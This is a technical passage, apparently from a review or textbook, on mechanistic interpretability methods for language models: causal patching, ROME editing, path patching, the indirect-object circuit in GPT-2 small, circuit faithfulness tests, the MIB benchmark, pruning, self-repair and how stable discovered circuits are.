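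Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. For each fact, they measured the effect of restoring MLP outputs around a given layer, then used ROME to edit the fact at that layer. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should be more successful at layers where restoration has a larger effect.

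Restoration effects did not predict editing success. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the restoration effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts also had their largest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range researchers usually edited, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

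One reason for caution is that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, leaving little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. That left much more to explain, but the restoration effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

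Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. Restoring activations shows where the model carries information about a fact during a run, which may differ from where a change to the weights can alter the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact there, and a layer profile is a poor guide to where to edit. Comparing edits at several layers directly is a better way to choose where to change a fact.

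ROME's edits may also mainly change the link between particular words, rather than what one would ordinarily call a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* tested whether the edits carried over to synonyms and to reversed statements of the same relation. They carried over much less often than they produced the requested answer.

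## Finding the token positions and the routes between them

In the apple sentence, a duplicate-token head contributes to the answer at one token, the second "John". A single score for that head combines this contribution with whatever the head does at the other thirteen tokens. A researcher can score a component at one position by patching its activation only at that position. Attribution patching produces a score for every component at every position, so keeping the scores separate requires only more storage.

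Adding the scores over positions can go wrong in two ways, as these invented heads show:

| | Second "John" | Final "to" | Twelve other positions, in total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Head B | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Head C | 0 | +0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |

Head A has the largest effect at any single position but the smallest sum, because its two effects cancel. Head B ranks first only because it has a small effect at almost every position. Summing absolute values would fix head A's ranking, but head B would still rank above head C.

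Both problems occur in practice. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the apple-sentence task. Letting signs cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, and ranking by the largest score at any one position instead of the absolute total changed 17.5%. Repeating the ranking on different subsets of the data changed less than 4%. Cancellation was milder in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which uses prompts with a repeated prefix. Adding signed scores over positions removed 7–13% of the absolute total. In those models, 64–74% of the total was at the position where the model makes its prediction.

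The counterfactual prompt limits which positions can have nonzero scores. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so if the two prompts first differ at the second "John", every activation before it is identical in both runs. The first nine positions therefore score exactly zero, whatever the model computes there. Detecting computation at the first "John" or the "went" after it requires a counterfactual prompt that also changes the earlier names.

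### Prompts of different lengths

Position scores are easy to average when every prompt comes from one template, but different templates can put different kinds of words at the same position. In "Then, Mary and John were thinking about going to the store. John wanted to give an apple to", the second "John" is the fourteenth token, and the tenth is the "to" after "going". If another prompt repeats the name at the tenth token, averaging the two prompts' scores at that position would mix a name with a preposition.

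One solution is to label tokens by role. Across their fifteen templates, Wang and colleagues tracked five roles: the right name, the two occurrences of the repeated name, the token after the first occurrence, and the final token. Haklay and colleagues extend this to whole prompts with what they call a dataset schema, an ordered list of spans that covers every token. Their handwritten schema for the apple sentence has nine:

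| Span | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Prefix | When |
| Right name | Mary |
| Conjunction | and |
| Repeated name, first time | John |
| Token after it | went |
| First action | to the store, |
| Repeated name, second time | John |
| Second action | gave an apple |
| End | to |

A span can have a different length in each prompt. Its score is the sum of the scores inside it, averaged over prompts. The scores keep their signs when summed, so positive and negative effects can still cancel within a long span.

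The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, because information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. "When John and Mary went to the store" reverses the two names, so Haklay and colleagues put such sentences in a separate dataset. One schema could cover both orders only if it put both names in a single span, which would mix the signals the task depends on.

They also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas and apply them. Claude did better when they marked the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive. In one task, the studied model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span when it had no marks. The marks led it to separate the century from the last two digits, as the human schema does, and the resulting small circuits matched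 the studied model better.

### Scoring connections across positions

Ordinary edge attribution patching scores a connection between two components at the same position. Position-aware edge attribution patching, the method of Haklay and colleagues, keeps a separate score for that connection at each position and adds connections that run between positions. Since only attention moves information across positions, each of these belongs to one head and links an earlier position *s* to the position *t* where the head writes. There are three kinds:

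| Connection | What takes its counterfactual value |
|---|---|
| Value | The value vector at *s*, with the attention weights unchanged |
| Key | The key at *s*, which changes the attention weights |
| Query | The query at *t*, but only where the head compares it with the key at *s* |

For each kind, the method recomputes the head's output exactly, giving *a*\*, and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model:

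$$\hat{I} = \left(a^{*}_t - a_t\right)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_t}$$

Because it recomputes the softmax, the score avoids the saturation error at that head.

Separating positions makes the search much larger. On the apple-sentence task, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections without positions and about 593,000 with them. Llama 3 8B has about 25.7 million with positions. The method builds a circuit backwards from the output, as Hanna and colleagues do, then removes any node that has no path from the input.

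Haklay and colleagues compared position-aware circuits with position-blind ones, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. They mainly measured how often the circuit's most probable token matched the full model's. On the task with years, position-aware circuits did about as well as position-blind ones with "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges". Haklay and colleagues report the comparison as curves, without a single figure for the gain. Position-aware circuits also reached high agreement at much smaller sizes on the apple-sentence task in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama.

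Some of this gain comes from how the comparison is set up, because a position-blind circuit must keep each connection at every position, even if it matters at only one. Removing those extra connections is still the practical reason to separate positions, since a smaller circuit leaves less to explain.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head's output can change because it attends to different positions or because the vectors it copies from them have changed. Writing Δ for the counterfactual value minus the clean one, the change in the output at position *t* splits exactly into three parts:

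$$\Delta a_t = W_O\Big[\underbrace{\sum_s \Delta A_{t,s}\, v_s}_{\text{where it attends}} + \underbrace{\sum_s A_{t,s}\,\Delta v_s}_{\text{what it copies}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \Delta A_{t,s}\,\Delta v_s}_{\text{both together}}\Big]$$

One can measure the effect of a head's attention pattern by replacing it with the counterfactual pattern while keeping the head's values from the clean run. Replacing the values while keeping the clean pattern measures the effect of the values.

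Take an invented name mover that puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on the first "John". Attending fully to Mary would add 5 to the logit difference and attending fully to John would subtract 5, so the head contributes 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Two of the counterfactual prompts from earlier give opposite results:

| Counterfactual prompt | Clean contribution | Only the pattern patched | Only the values patched |
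|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| First "Mary" becomes "Alice" | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Replacing the second "John" makes the head attend to the other name but doesn't change the values at the first two names. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" doesn't change where the head attends, but the name at that position is different. So the same head seems to depend only on its pattern with the first replacement and only on its values with the second. A claim that a head matters "through its attention pattern" is incomplete unless it specifies the counterfactual prompt.

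A head's attention pattern depends on both queries and keys. Patching the query at "to" tests information that has reached the final position, while patching a key tests information at the position the head reads from.

In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so changing a shared key would affect all of them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model that processes images and text, in which four heads share each set. To change only one head, it recomputes that head's attention scores from the replaced keys and leaves the other three heads unchanged. It also repeats every patch on the same number of randomly chosen heads, to check that the effect is specific to the chosen heads.

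### Isolating one route

Suppose patching the query of a name mover changes the answer. The next step is to find which earlier heads determined that query. An S-inhibition head's total effect cannot settle this, because the head could also act through other components. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates the route from one sender to one receiver. For a head that may affect the name movers' queries, it takes four runs:

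1. Run the model on a prompt with three unrelated names and save the sender's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output from step 1, holding every other head at its clean output. Record the queries that the name movers would now compute.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the name movers' queries with the recorded ones. Let everything after them respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

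Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks any route that passes through them. But the MLP blocks are still recomputed, so the effect measured for the sender includes anything they do with its output on the way. Path patching therefore tests routes between heads, and it can't show that a route bypasses the MLP blocks. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a general way of stating and testing which routes matter.

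Step 4 also measures everything the receiver does afterwards, by whatever route. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate a complete path from the input to the output instead. They pass a change along one chain of components, calculating how each component *b* would respond to the change from the component *a* before it:

$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

Here *x*<sub>*b*</sub> is the component's clean input and *f*<sub>*b*</sub> is the function the component computes. Only Δ<sub>*b*</sub> passes to the next component in the chain, so no other route adds to the score.

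The number of complete paths grows exponentially with depth, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the output and extend a path only while its effect stays above a threshold. On the apple-sentence task in GPT-2 small, this recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but only 47.6% of its connections. On the benchmark's measure of retained performance, the method scored 2.24, close to the 2.30 from patching individual connections exactly. In Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.35, compared with 1.21 for exact patching. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too little of the larger model.

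### The route to "Mary"

Wang and colleagues traced the apple-sentence task backwards from the answer, looking for the heads that affected those they had already found. Each step followed a different input:

1. **To the output.** They patched the direct route from each head at "to" to the logits. Patching three heads, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching the two negative name movers raised it.
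2. **To the name movers' queries.** Four S-inhibition heads mattered most. Patching all four routes together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".
3. **To the S-inhibition heads' values.** These heads attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Of the four heads that supplied the information there, two attend to the first "John" and two to the token after it.
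4. **To the keys at "went".** The heads that attend to the token after the first "John" are induction heads, which normally continue a repeated sequence. They find "went" because two earlier heads have copied information about "John" there from the token before.

In the second step, they tested only the name movers' queries. They left out the values because those heads evidently copy names, and the keys because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. For the S-inhibition heads, they tested all three inputs. The queries had no significant effect, while the keys led them to three more heads with less distinct attention patterns.

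The full circuit has 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues count at particular positions. Below, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9.

| Group | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Marks "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat |
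| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Signals the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Mostly matters when the name movers are missing |

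These 26 nodes are only about 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position.

If the model depends on detecting repeats, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift. GPT-2 small then rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual sentences. With an extra sentence that repeated "John", the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

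### Freezing attention across a whole model

In the apple sentence, much of the computation changes where the name movers attend. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) suggests that, on many other tasks, patching affects the answer mostly in ways other than changing where heads attend. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole residual-stream vector at one position and layer with its value from another prompt, then repeated the patch with the attention weights of every later head frozen at their values from the unpatched run. Across 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, from 78 tasks and six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, 90% of the summed effect remained.

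Heads with frozen attention weights still move information, because they carry the changed values from the positions they already attended to. The result therefore concerns changes in where heads attend, and provides little evidence about how much the model needs attention overall. It is also a total over many tasks, which can hide cases where the pattern matters a great deal. Swapping the second name in the apple sentence leaves the values that a name mover copies from unchanged, so freezing its pattern would block most of its contribution to the change.

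The result was different when Tanyel and Ayvaz used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the residual stream and patches only the component along it. Freezing attention removed 39% of the summed effect of these learned directions and 58% of the amount by which they exceeded the effect of patching the whole vector.

The example is a film review containing the words "I cherished it", given to Qwen2.5 0.5B. Patching the whole vector at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the gap between the two prompts. Patching the learned direction moved it by 86%, but only by 9% with attention frozen. So nearly all of the extra effect came from changes in attention that patching the whole vector did not produce. Patching the whole vector is therefore the safer way to measure how much the model itself relies on a changed attention pattern.

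### What the attention pattern responds to

Path patching shows that the S-inhibition heads set the name movers' attention, but not which property of the sentence they pass on. They could identify the name to avoid ("John") or its position. Wang and colleagues separated these by taking the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which one signal changed and the other did not. The resulting logit differences were:

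| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal lowers the logit difference by about 4.6, reversing the name signal lowers it by about 2.0, and the two effects roughly add up. The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position signal in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name had less than 8%.

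*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a similar control when patching heads with activations from another prompt. It also patches in activations from a second prompt that follows the same rule but contains unrelated tokens. If this patch still restores the answer, the heads must be passing on information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

Such contrasts can only separate possibilities that someone thought to vary. Wang and colleagues lengthened the start of the sentence without changing the distance between the two occurrences of "John", then patched in the S-inhibition outputs from the longer sentence. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. This ruled out absolute position as the signal and fitted their guess that the signal encoded distance. But the longer opening also left the first "John" on the same side of "and", and Kissane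 and colleagues later found that this side was what mattered.

Patching a query or key replaces everything the vector encodes. It can show that a head's attention pattern matters and which earlier nodes set that pattern, but not which property the query and key match on. Finding that property requires further contrasts like these, or an account of attention in terms of features.

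## Testing whether the chosen nodes carry the behaviour

Each node's score comes from changing that node alone while the rest of the model runs normally. The scores therefore show which nodes matter individually, but not whether the high-scoring nodes could produce "Mary" without the others. If two heads are redundant, for example, both score zero, and a circuit built from the high-scoring nodes omits both. Patching every combination of nodes would reveal such redundancy, but *n* nodes have 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so researchers choose one set and test it as a whole.

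### Keeping the set and removing it

To test whether a set of nodes is sufficient, a researcher sets every node outside the set to its counterfactual value, lets the nodes inside compute as usual from their inputs, and measures the logit difference. To test whether the set is necessary, the researcher replaces the values of the nodes inside it and lets the others compute as usual.

Faithfulness puts the result of the sufficiency test on a scale that runs from an empty circuit to the full model:

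$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m*(*C*) is the metric with only the circuit kept, *m*(*M*) is the metric in the full model, and *m*(∅) is the metric when every node takes its counterfactual value. Arora and colleagues put the result of the necessity test through the same formula and call it completeness. Despite the name, a perfect circuit scores 0 on completeness, because none of the behaviour should remain without it. Here is an invented case:

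| Run | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 | 1 |
| Every node replaced | −1.0 | 0 |
| Only the circuit kept | 2.6 | Faithfulness 0.9 |
| Only the circuit replaced | 0.2 | Completeness 0.3 |

The circuit alone recovers 90% of the gap. Without the circuit, the rest of the model still recovers 30%, so the circuit omits nodes that can produce part of the behaviour.

A set can pass one test and fail the other. If two separate routes each lead to the right answer, keeping only one gives a score of 1, and so does removing it. A node that every route depends on gives a score of 0 in both tests, because removing it destroys the behaviour and keeping it alone doesn't restore it. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found sets of about 200 MLP neurons that do well on both tests, with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

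Redundancy also means that more than one circuit can be faithful. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with little overlap both preserve a model's accuracy if they meet two conditions. Their connections must contribute almost the same amount to the logits, and the right answer's logit must exceed every other answer's by more than twice the largest discrepancy. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, so it doesn't show how often real models contain one. Chen and colleagues argue that standard searches often find only some of the redundant connections, so the resulting circuits omit key mechanisms and differ between runs.

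These tests are needed even when the chosen nodes resemble a known circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from edge attribution patching were sometimes unfaithful despite sharing most of their nodes with circuits found by hand.

### Measuring faithfulness at many sizes

A faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size, since the full model always scores 1. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, therefore tests circuits of many sizes. Its localisation track covers the apple-sentence task, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers, and easy and hard school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark includes only model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy. A separate track tests dictionary features and other ways of describing activations.

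Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the scoring. Entrants submit importance scores, and the benchmark builds nine circuits from them, which keep between 0.1% and 50% of the model. It gives everything outside each circuit its counterfactual value and plots faithfulness against size. Two numbers summarise the curve:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
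- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

These invented methods show how far the two can disagree:

| Share of the model kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **CPR** | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| **CMD** | 0.07 | 0.67 |

Method B has the higher CPR, although its small circuits do nothing and its large ones favour the right answer twice as strongly as the model does. CPR is suited to finding the parts that help the model do well, while CMD is better for explaining what the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer. Both metrics use only the sufficiency test, so a circuit may score well even if the model doesn't need it.

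Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that large circuits dominate CPR because the area is computed on a linear scale of circuit size. Circuits that keep 10% of the model or less determine only about a tenth of the total. Even a random ordering of the components scores about 0.25, because faithfulness must reach 1 once the circuit includes everything.

That baseline matters when comparing circuits made of nodes with circuits made of connections. Arad and colleagues give these CPR scores on the private test set, where IG stands for integrated gradients:

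| Model and task | Nodes | Nodes, with IG | Connections | Connections, with IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, apple-sentence task | 0.28 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| Gemma 2 2B, apple-sentence task | 0.30 | 1.52 | 1.29 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, apple-sentence task | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 1.69 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

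Without integrated gradients, node circuits scored between 0.26 and 0.30 on seven of the eleven combinations, barely better than a random ordering. But on multiple-choice questions in the two larger models, they matched or beat connection circuits.

Part of the gap arises because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing connections towards circuit size. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 of these, or 1.3% of the model's total. A node circuit that includes one such head is already larger than a 1% circuit, even if only two or three of the head's connections matter. The low scores are a reason to select connections instead of nodes when the aim is a small working circuit, but they are weaker evidence that node scores identify the wrong nodes.

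### What the shared task added

In 2025, three teams entered eight methods in a shared task based on this track. One team, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, combined existing methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025). Their parallel ensemble averages each connection's scores from three versions of edge attribution patching. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

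Across the three combinations tested, the average CPR was 1.59 for EAP-IG alone, 1.59 for the parallel ensemble, 1.75 for the sequential one and 1.83 for the hybrid. The parallel ensemble, which averages the fast methods, gave no overall gain because it raised the score on the apple-sentence task but lowered it on multiple choice from 1.15 to 0.79. EAP-IG alone already had an average CMD of 0.03, which left little room to improve, and the hybrid had the same average.

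In another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how to build a circuit from them. They recalculated the scores on resampled prompts and discarded connections whose scores had an unstable sign. They then filled a fixed proportion of the circuit with the strongest positive connections and chose the rest by absolute value. Finally, they replaced the usual greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score.

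Arad and colleagues report modest gains from this method, which raised CPR on the apple-sentence task from 2.08 to 2.39 in Llama but lowered it from 3.20 to 3.01 in Gemma. Integer programming produced much higher total scores than the greedy search without making the circuits much more faithful, which suggests that errors in the scores matter more than the search. Integer programming is also slow on large models, and the best proportion of positive connections has to be tuned for each model and task.

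Changing how nodes are scored may help more. In their work on neurons, Arora and colleagues found that RelP, which replaces the gradient with a propagation coefficient, was the best attribution method they tried on MIB. The method that led the leaderboard in September 2026 doesn't score nodes one by one.

### Learning which nodes to keep

Instead of scoring nodes and then testing a set, one can train the selection directly. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, give each node *i* a mask *m<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, which mixes its two activations:

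$$h_i = m_i\,h_i^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_i)\,h_i^{\text{cf}}$$

With a mask of 1 the node runs normally, and with a mask of 0 it takes its counterfactual value. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{\text{masked}}\big) + \lambda \sum_i \Pr(m_i \neq 0)$$

The first term keeps the output distribution close to the full model's. The penalty pushes each mask to zero unless keeping the node improves the match enough to outweigh the penalty. Random noise during training drives most masks close to 0 or 1, and nodes with masks above a threshold are kept. Because all the masks are applied at once, training adjusts each one according to what its node contributes when much of the model is already missing, as in the sufficiency test.

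"Multi-granular" means that the method trains masks for whole attention sublayers and MLP blocks, for single heads, and for single neurons, all in one run. Removing a block removes everything inside it. Haider and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with the apple-sentence task, a pronoun task ("So Evan is a really great friend, isn't", where the answer is "he") and the task of completing a war's end date with a later year:

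| | Apple-sentence task | Pronouns | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads kept, of 144 | 21 | 37 | 28 |
| MLP blocks kept, of 12 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Hidden MLP neurons removed | 33% | 96% | 88% |
| Metric in the full model | 3.18 | 2.62 | 0.37 |
| Metric in the circuit | 3.20 | 2.62 | 0.39 |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

On the apple-sentence task, edge attribution patching kept 116 heads at the same sparsity, and its circuit scored the wrong name 0.18 higher than the correct one. Edge pruning kept 41 heads and had a lower KL divergence, 0.36, so its circuit reproduced the full distribution better. Node pruning used 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 33 GB for edge pruning and 73 GB for edge attribution patching, but it doesn't identify which of the kept nodes exchange information.

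The numbers of heads and MLP blocks chosen partly reflect the researchers' settings. The researchers multiplied the penalty by 3.0 for heads but only 0.1 for MLP blocks, so comparing the two numbers within one task gives weak evidence. Comparing across tasks gives better evidence, because the number of MLP blocks fell from twelve to three under the same settings.

The apple-sentence circuit also lacks heads that other evidence shows to be important. All its heads are in layers 0, 9, 10 and 11 (counting from zero), but the four S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to "John", are in layers 7 and 8. The choice of counterfactual prompt could explain this. If the prompt changes the names but keeps their order, the S-inhibition heads send nearly the same position signal in both runs, so replacing their outputs has little effect. A circuit that is sufficient for one kind of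 counterfactual prompt can therefore omit a central step.

Penalty methods have another drawback, which is that each value of λ gives a circuit of one size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues remove the penalty in their method, MAttr. At each training step it draws a random budget *k* and sets the masks to

$$m_i = \operatorname{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k)$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the node's learned score and *c<sub>k</sub>* is the constant that makes the masks add up to *k*. Suppose three nodes have scores of 2, 0 and −2. A budget of 1 gives masks of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask rises with the budget, so training produces a single ordering of the nodes from which one can cut a circuit of any size.

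As of September 2026, the version of MAttr that scores connections ranked first on MIB's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. In the invented example at the start of this section, a faithfulness of 5.6 would mean a logit difference of 21.4, far above the full model's 3.0. MAttr trains its scores to maximise the logit difference, which raises CPR, but the resulting circuit may poorly describe how the intact model behaves.

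Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness far above 1 at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. They propose measuring compactness, which counts how often the circuit favours the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, MAttr scored higher than integrated gradients for some types of node and slightly lower for others.

MAttr's rankings of heads and MLP blocks were similar overall to those from exact patching. The gradient methods that did poorly on the benchmark ranked heads much as MAttr did but ranked MLP blocks differently, so exact patching is most worthwhile for MLP scores.

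### When later components compensate

A node that normally contributes to the behaviour can look unimportant when removed if later components compensate, as the eight backup name movers do in the apple-sentence circuit. McGrath and colleagues found that when they replaced the output of an entire attention layer on factual prompts, another attention layer partly compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's leading token, also compensate by lowering it less when an earlier layer has stopped raising it.

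McGrath and colleagues saw such backups even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

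$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes in the rest of the model offset 60% of the 0.5 reduction.

In Pythia 1B, many heads showed this pattern on average over a million tokens. It also appeared in the later layers of other models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Replacing a helpful head sometimes even raised the logit. For some heads, the direct effect and the change in the logit had no clear relation. Assuming that a fixed share of every head's effect is hidden, say 70%, therefore wouldn't correct the patching scores.

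Some of the repair needs no backup component. Replacing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream usually shortens the stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller scale, *S*′ instead of *S*, and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else responds, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

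Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Normalisation should matter less when the metric is a logit difference, because the rescaling multiplies a smaller number. If the difference is 3, rescaling adds back only 0.06.

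The patching score still correctly measures what happens when the node changes, but not how much the node normally contributes. A direct effect much larger than the total effect may mean that other nodes are compensating, and patching the node together with its suspected backups can test for this. Nodes outside the circuit can compensate in the necessity test but not in the sufficiency test, which holds them at their counterfactual values. A small fall in the necessity test may therefore mean either that the circuit did little or that other nodes compensated for it.

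### How much circuits change between searches

A circuit can pass these tests and still depend heavily on the prompts and settings used to find it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much a connection's effect varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean when they computed the effect exactly, and often exceeded the mean when they estimated it with edge attribution patching.

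Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of about 5% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify a strong connection, but many connections near the cut-off have similar averages, so small changes in these averages determine which connections enter the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues then used EAP-IG to find circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 new prompt sets from the original one, with replacement, and searched again each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

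| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Prompts reworded | 0.80 | 15% |

An index of 0.56 means that two 100-connection circuits share about 72 connections. The last row leaves out subject-verb agreement, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

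Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven combinations of settings produced apple-sentence circuits of 3 to 12 connections, one of which had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with the median circuit. But all seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they failed as explanations. The later-year task gives stronger evidence of instability, because six of its seven circuits matched the model on about 80% of prompts, yet some had an index below 0.1 with the median circuit.

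The rule for breaking ties between equally scored heads can change how similar two models appear. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The models' ten highest-scoring heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when random choice did. A rule that takes the lowest-numbered head, for example, will select the same heads in both models whenever enough of them tie. The overlap between groups of connections, rather than heads, was low and sometimes close to chance.

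A careful study should therefore publish:

- the logit differences for the full model, the empty circuit, the circuit alone and the model without the circuit, all on prompts that played no part in the search;
- faithfulness at several sizes, next to random circuits of the same sizes;
- the counterfactual prompts, replacement values, scoring method, cut-off and tie-breaking rule, and what happens to the circuit when each one changes;
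- any nodes whose direct effect greatly exceeds their total effect, and the result of removing them together with likely backups;
- the average Jaccard index and the variation in faithfulness over at least 100 resampled prompt sets, with a count of how often each node or connection appears.

For the last of these, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of 100 connections each share about 89. The counts are still useful below that threshold because the index treats every connection equally, and a few strong connections may appear in all 100 circuits while the weak ones around them change.

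## Checking whether the located parts are specific to the task

Removing the first MLP block of GPT-2 small reverses the model's preference for "Mary", but that block strongly affects the model's output on any task. A circuit can likewise pass the necessity test because its components are necessary for everything the model does. Researchers need results from other tasks to detect this.

### Removing another task's circuit

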